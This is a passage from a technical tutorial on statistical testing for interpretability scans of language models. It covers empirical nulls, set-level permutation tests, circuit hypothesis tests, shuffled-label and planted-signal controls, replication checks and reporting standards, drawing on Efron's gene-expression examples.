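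An empirical null can show that a latent's association with a behaviour is unusually strong, but not that the latent causes the behaviour, so it is best used to choose candidates for an intervention. *ObserverBench* (2026), for example, ranks 784 heads by their attention patterns, ablates the top 32 on separate prompts, keeps eight, and compares these with matched control heads on 256 further prompts.

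### Two null hypotheses for a set

A circuit is a set of components, so it needs a test for the whole set. Geneticists have a similar problem when they ask whether a group of related genes is linked to a disease. In an example from Efron, with 10,100 genes measured in 50 samples, one group of 15 genes had an average z-value of 0.842. He tested the group in two ways.

The first test drew random sets of 15 genes from the full list. Only one set in 500 had a higher average than the group, so the p-value was 0.002. The second test kept the 15 genes together and shuffled the sample labels, which gave a p-value of 0.048. The genes in the group tend to be active in the same samples, so their scores rise and fall together by chance. Only the second test preserves this correlation. An average correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to explain the difference between the two p-values.

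The tests have different null hypotheses. Comparing the genes with random sets tests whether they score higher than genes chosen at random, while shuffling the labels tests whether they have any link to the disease.

Shuffling labels can give a smaller p-value than drawing random gene sets. In the BRCA data, the real scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5, while the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 1. In a constructed example, 15 uncorrelated genes from such a study have an average score of 0.6. The averages of random sets have a standard deviation of 1.5/√15 = 0.39, which gives a p-value of 0.06. With shuffled labels, the standard deviation is 0.26 and the p-value is 0.01. The group has some link to the labels, but many other genes do too, so its average is less unusual among random sets.

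Efron and Robert Tibshirani proposed a compromise called restandardisation, which would work like this for a set of features:

1. Compute the average score of the set. Subtract the average over all features, and divide by the standard deviation over all features.
2. Shuffle the labels, recompute every score, and repeat step 1 with the new averages and standard deviation.
3. Do this many times, and count how often the shuffled result is at least as high as the real one.

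Shuffling preserves the correlations within the set, while step 1 measures the set against the other features in the same scan. In the constructed example, the real average becomes 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and the p-value is 0.06, the same as with random sets. This division serves the same purpose as dividing by σ₀ in an empirical null.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for circuits:

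- Equivalence: the circuit alone should be about as likely to outperform the full model on a given prompt as to do worse.
- Independence: if the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter.

They applied the tests to two artificial circuits built into models by design and four that earlier researchers had found in trained models.

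| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a range of years | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no violation, and a test with little power can miss one. Shi and colleagues did not measure the power of the first two tests.

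The minimality test resembles an empirical null because its baseline comes from the model itself. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the added edges, which they assumed were irrelevant, and recorded the average absolute change in performance. A real edge counts as unnecessary if the data show, after a Bonferroni correction, that its effect does not exceed at least 90% of the effects of random edges.

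In the Python circuit, all the random edges had effects close to zero, so even a tiny effect was enough for an edge to pass. The researchers could still remove a few of that circuit's edges, about half of the edges in the years circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit without making any of the three noticeably less faithful to the full model.

Other tests compared circuits with random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one.

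The choice of random components matters for heads as well. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of 100 heads with random sets in a model that processes images. One set beat all 20 random sets matched on both layer and attention to the image, but it did not beat all 20 random sets matched on layer alone.

Comparison with random heads can also be too weak a test. Huang's top five heads, chosen on one half of the prompts, had a larger average effect on the other half than any of 1,000 random sets of five. But the ranking was nearly the same on both halves, so the top five were almost certain to have a larger effect than random sets, even if no head had a special role in copying. Huang therefore tested whether the heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run.

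### Repeating the whole search

Comparing against random sets also fails to account for the search that selected the heads. A model with 384 heads has about 10²² possible sets of 12, and a search through some of them may find one that performs well by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) addresses this by repeating the entire search with shuffled labels.

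They gave Pythia-410M sequences of the letters B and C and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Their search ranks all 384 heads by attribution and keeps 192. It then tests these one at a time, keeps 48, and adds heads to a set until the set performs well enough or has 12 heads. A set's score combines how much of the change in preference ablation removes and how much patching can reproduce.

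To build the null distribution, they paired each prompt containing many Bs with one containing few and randomly swapped the labels within each pair. They did this 99 times, running the full search on the relabelled data each time. The score with the real labels was 2.69, higher than all 99 shuffled scores, so the p-value was 1/100. They could run this test only for letters in random order, because the three fixed orders produced the same pair of prompts every time.

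The procedure accounts for the search, but the null hypothesis it tests is easy to reject. The score cannot exceed the total change in preference, and with 96 pairs, swapping labels typically cancels all but about a tenth of that change. No set of heads could score 2.69 on such data. The test therefore shows little more than that the model responds to the number of Bs. A stricter comparison would keep the real labels and repeat the search without the chosen heads. If that search found another set that did as well, the original heads would not be uniquely important.

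Li and colleagues also tested attention heads on a different task, in which the model read 16 short reports and answered yes or no to whether more of them supported one state than another. Ablating eight heads chosen using only letter sequences lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers. The search never used these reports, so overfitting to the letter sequences cannot explain the difference. But the letter prompts for this test also required a yes or no, so the heads may help the model produce those words rather than weigh the evidence.

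## Checking a calibrated scan with planted signals and new data

After fitting a null and drawing up a shortlist, a researcher can first check whether the scores rule out the fitted null. If they don't, the researcher can rerun the scan on data with known answers, and then repeat it on new prompts.

### Impossible counts

The proportion of null features, p₀, cannot exceed 1, so an estimate above 1, such as the 1.2 that N(0,1) gave for the HIV gene data, means that the null is wrong. A null that is too narrow is harder to detect this way because it lowers the estimate of p₀, as in the constructed scan with a σ₀ of 1.4.

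The rule also applies to any range of scores. If a fitted null predicts 900 null latents with scores between 2 and 3, but the scan has only 700 latents in total in that range, the null must be wrong.

### Trying every null that the scores allow

The confidence region of Roquain and Verzelen turns this rule into a formal test. If at most 10% of features are informative, a candidate null fails when, for any two scores a and b,

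0.9 × (candidate's probability between a and b) − (observed share between a and b) > 2c

where

c = √(0.9 × ln(2/α) / 2n)

Here n is the number of features and 1 − α is the confidence level. For a range that includes a whole tail, the margin is c instead of 2c.

If the scores are independent and the 10% limit is right, the true null is among the surviving nulls with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, Benjamini–Hochberg run with the true null would also select any feature that it selects under every surviving null.

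In the constructed scan of 16,384 latents, the null scores follow N(0, 1.4²). At 90% confidence, c is 0.0091. Under N(0,1), at least 10,067 null latents should score between −1 and 1, but only about 8,343 latents do. This shortfall of about 1,724 is far more than the 297 allowed by the margin of 2c, so N(0,1) fails.

Many other nulls also pass the test. With δ₀ fixed at 0, σ₀ can range from about 1.25 to 1.6. If 90% of latents are null, between 20 and 183 of the 200 latents beyond ±4 would be null, depending on σ₀. To expect at most one null latent under all of these nulls, a researcher would have to raise the cutoff to about 6.4. The range is this wide partly because the test allows informative scores to follow any distribution and uses a conservative margin for sampling error.

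Roquain and Verzelen found that N(0,1) failed on many real datasets with a 10% limit, but at least one normal null passed on every dataset they examined. This supports Efron's decision to estimate the null's centre and width but keep its normal shape.

### Shuffled labels

Passing these tests shows only that a null is compatible with the scores. Controls test the whole procedure on data where the researcher knows the right answer.

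In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) build two controls into a system that searches DNA and RNA sequences for features that predict a biological outcome. The system tests whether the selection procedure picks a feature again on random halves of the data, whether the feature predicts the outcome in held-out sequences, and whether the model gets worse without it.

The first control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the tests. No feature should pass, and the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The selection procedure returns up to ten features even when the labels are meaningless, so its warning sign is that it selects the same features repeatedly across random halves.

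Saveliev and colleagues treat this control as pass or fail, and the system rejects an analysis that fails. They do give figures for a related comparison, in which they trained models to predict whether a protein called PTBP1 silences or enhances a segment of RNA. With real labels, the models had average AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 on held-out data. With shuffled training labels, the range was 0.51 to 0.61, and its top is above 0.584, the lowest score that the held-out set can distinguish from chance. Luck could explain this, since there were 20 combinations of model and feature generator, but it is a good reason to compare real results with shuffled ones as well as with 0.5.

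In a calibrated scan, the researcher should refit the null after each shuffle. Discoveries on shuffled data would reveal a faulty formula or a poor fitting method. But shuffling removes the effects of confounders, so finding none does not confirm that 1.4 is the right width for the real scan.

### Features that should show nothing

Features with no real link to the behaviour are a harder test, because the researcher can score them with the real labels. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) uses such controls for an experiment that switches off genes in individual cells. The positive controls are 50 genes that the experiment targeted directly. The 950 negative controls each pair a gene with molecular guides that target nothing.

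All five methods in the comparison gave the positive controls p-values near zero. Two of them also gave too many small p-values to the negative controls, a problem that a researcher who checked only the positive controls would have missed.

A scan for hedging could use the latents for units of measurement or programming syntax as negative controls. Among 500 of them, about 25 should have p-values below 0.05 under the fitted null. If 80 do, the null is too narrow for these latents, and probably for others too.

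### Planting a signal

Saveliev and colleagues use their second control to check whether the system can detect a known effect. They simulate new labels that depend with moderate strength on five real features. Those features should rank highest for stability and pass the test on held-out data. Without this control, an empty shortlist is hard to interpret, because the method might miss real effects of the size that matters.

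Features correlated with the planted ones in such a run have a real association with the simulated labels, so not every other discovery is false. Suppose a planted latent has an expected z-value of 12, and another latent has a correlation of 0.4 with it. The second latent's expected z-value is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so it will often make the shortlist, which is correct if the test is for association. Saveliev and colleagues therefore use planted signals to measure recovery and shuffled labels to measure errors. Grouping near-duplicates only partly helps, because their system groups features with correlations of at least 0.8 and would leave these two latents separate.

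Simulated labels also remove most of the confounding in the original comparison, so the centre of the histogram may be narrower than in the real scan. To measure recovery under realistic conditions, a researcher can keep the real labels and alter the activations of a few randomly chosen latents. For example, they could make an SAE latent fire on some extra prompts that show the behaviour.

The table applies this to the constructed scan, assuming 10,000 prompts. The cutoff is 5.6, where the fitted null predicts one null latent.

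| Planted shift in z-value | Added correlation with the behaviour | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 96% |

An empty shortlist from this scan would be good evidence against a latent with a correlation of 0.08, but almost no evidence against one with a correlation of 0.04. The researcher should plant only a few dozen signals, because thousands would widen the null.

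### Why a good shortlist may not replicate

The obvious next step is to repeat the scan on new prompts and compare the shortlists. A poor match might mean that the null was wrong, but it might also mean that the scan had low power. Efron's power diagnostic helps to tell which is more likely. It estimates the average fdr of the informative features:

Σ fdr(zᵢ)(1 − fdr(zᵢ)) / Σ (1 − fdr(zᵢ))

The sums run over all features. Nobody knows which ones are informative, so the formula weights each feature by its estimated chance of being informative, 1 − fdr. A value near 0.2 is good because a typical informative feature would then make the shortlist.

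The prostate data's value of 0.68 is far higher, and only 11% of the informative genes have an fdr below 0.2. This explains why Efron expected so little overlap between the shortlists of two such studies. If about 420 genes are informative and each has the same 11% chance of making a list, about 46 will make the first list and only about five of those will also make the second. The overlap would be larger if some genes had much stronger effects than others. So few detections and so little overlap can occur even with a good null, and N(0,1) fits the centre of the prostate data well.

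The diagnostic can be too optimistic. In Efron's simulations, its true value was 0.32, but the estimates averaged 0.29 with the theoretical null and 0.23 with an empirical null.

Averaging the shortlisted features' scores on the new prompts is a better test of replication than counting how many pass the cutoff again. Suppose a shortlist has 50 latents with z-values above 3.4, of which 45 are informative with a true effect of 2.5. Only about eight of the 45 will exceed 3.4 on the new prompts. But the 50 latents will have an average score of about 2.25, whereas 50 null latents would average about 0, with a standard error of 0.14 if they are independent. If the shortlist includes both high and low scores, the researcher should reverse the sign of the low scorers' new scores before averaging.

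An average near zero suggests that the first shortlist was mostly chance, perhaps from an accidental imbalance between the prompt sets. A high average rules out that explanation but not a confounder shared by the original and new prompts, so the new prompts should come from a different source or have matched lengths and formats.

### Would more prompts help?

Efron's software also projects how the diagnostic would change with a larger sample. It multiplies the z-values of the estimated informative features by √c, where c is the factor by which the sample grows, and leaves the null scores unchanged. Doubling the prostate study's sample would lower the diagnostic from 0.68 to 0.44, and tripling it would lower the diagnostic to 0.34. For the HIV gene data, doubling the sample would lower it from 0.45 to 0.23.

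These projections may be too optimistic for a feature scan, because weak links and persistent confounding widen the centre of the z-value distribution as the sample grows. If these two effects account for all the extra width when σ₀ is 1.4, doubling the number of prompts raises σ₀ to 1.71. A latent's expected z-value would rise from 6 to 8.5, but its score after division by σ₀ would rise only from 4.3 to 5.0. If σ₀ stayed at 1.4, the score would rise to 6.1.

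When new prompts are scarce, a researcher can repeat the scan on random halves of the existing ones. Saveliev and colleagues use 50 random pairs of halves and record how often the procedure selects each feature. If it selects q of p features on average, the expected number of unreliable features selected in at least a share τ of the halves is at most

q² / [(2τ − 1)p]

A feature is unreliable here if the procedure selects it no more often than it would by picking q features at random. With 2,000 latents, 50 selections per half and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 1.6. It holds for any selection procedure, but it doesn't protect against confounding, which affects both halves equally. Each half also has less power than the full sample.

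### What to report

A reader can judge a calibrated scan only if the report gives enough detail to question the null. It should include at least the following:

- The number of candidate features before and after each filter, with the rule for each filter.
- The number of independent examples, counting documents or templates instead of tokens where appropriate.
- The estimates of δ₀, σ₀ and p₀ with their standard errors (from resampled prompts if the latents are correlated), the fitting method and the range of scores used.
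- The number of discoveries under both N(0,1) and the fitted null, using the same criterion.

The choice of null can change which kinds of features appear as well as how many. In the HIV gene data, 151 genes had an fdr below 0.2 under the empirical null. Only 20 of them passed under the theoretical null, and none of those had a negative score. Reporting only the theoretical result would have suggested that every difference went in one direction.

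The report should also give the results of the checks, including the share of planted signals recovered at each size and the power diagnostic. Researchers can publish a small file with the z-value, firing count and layer of every feature they tested. Others could then refit the null, try separate nulls for different groups of features, or apply their own cutoff.
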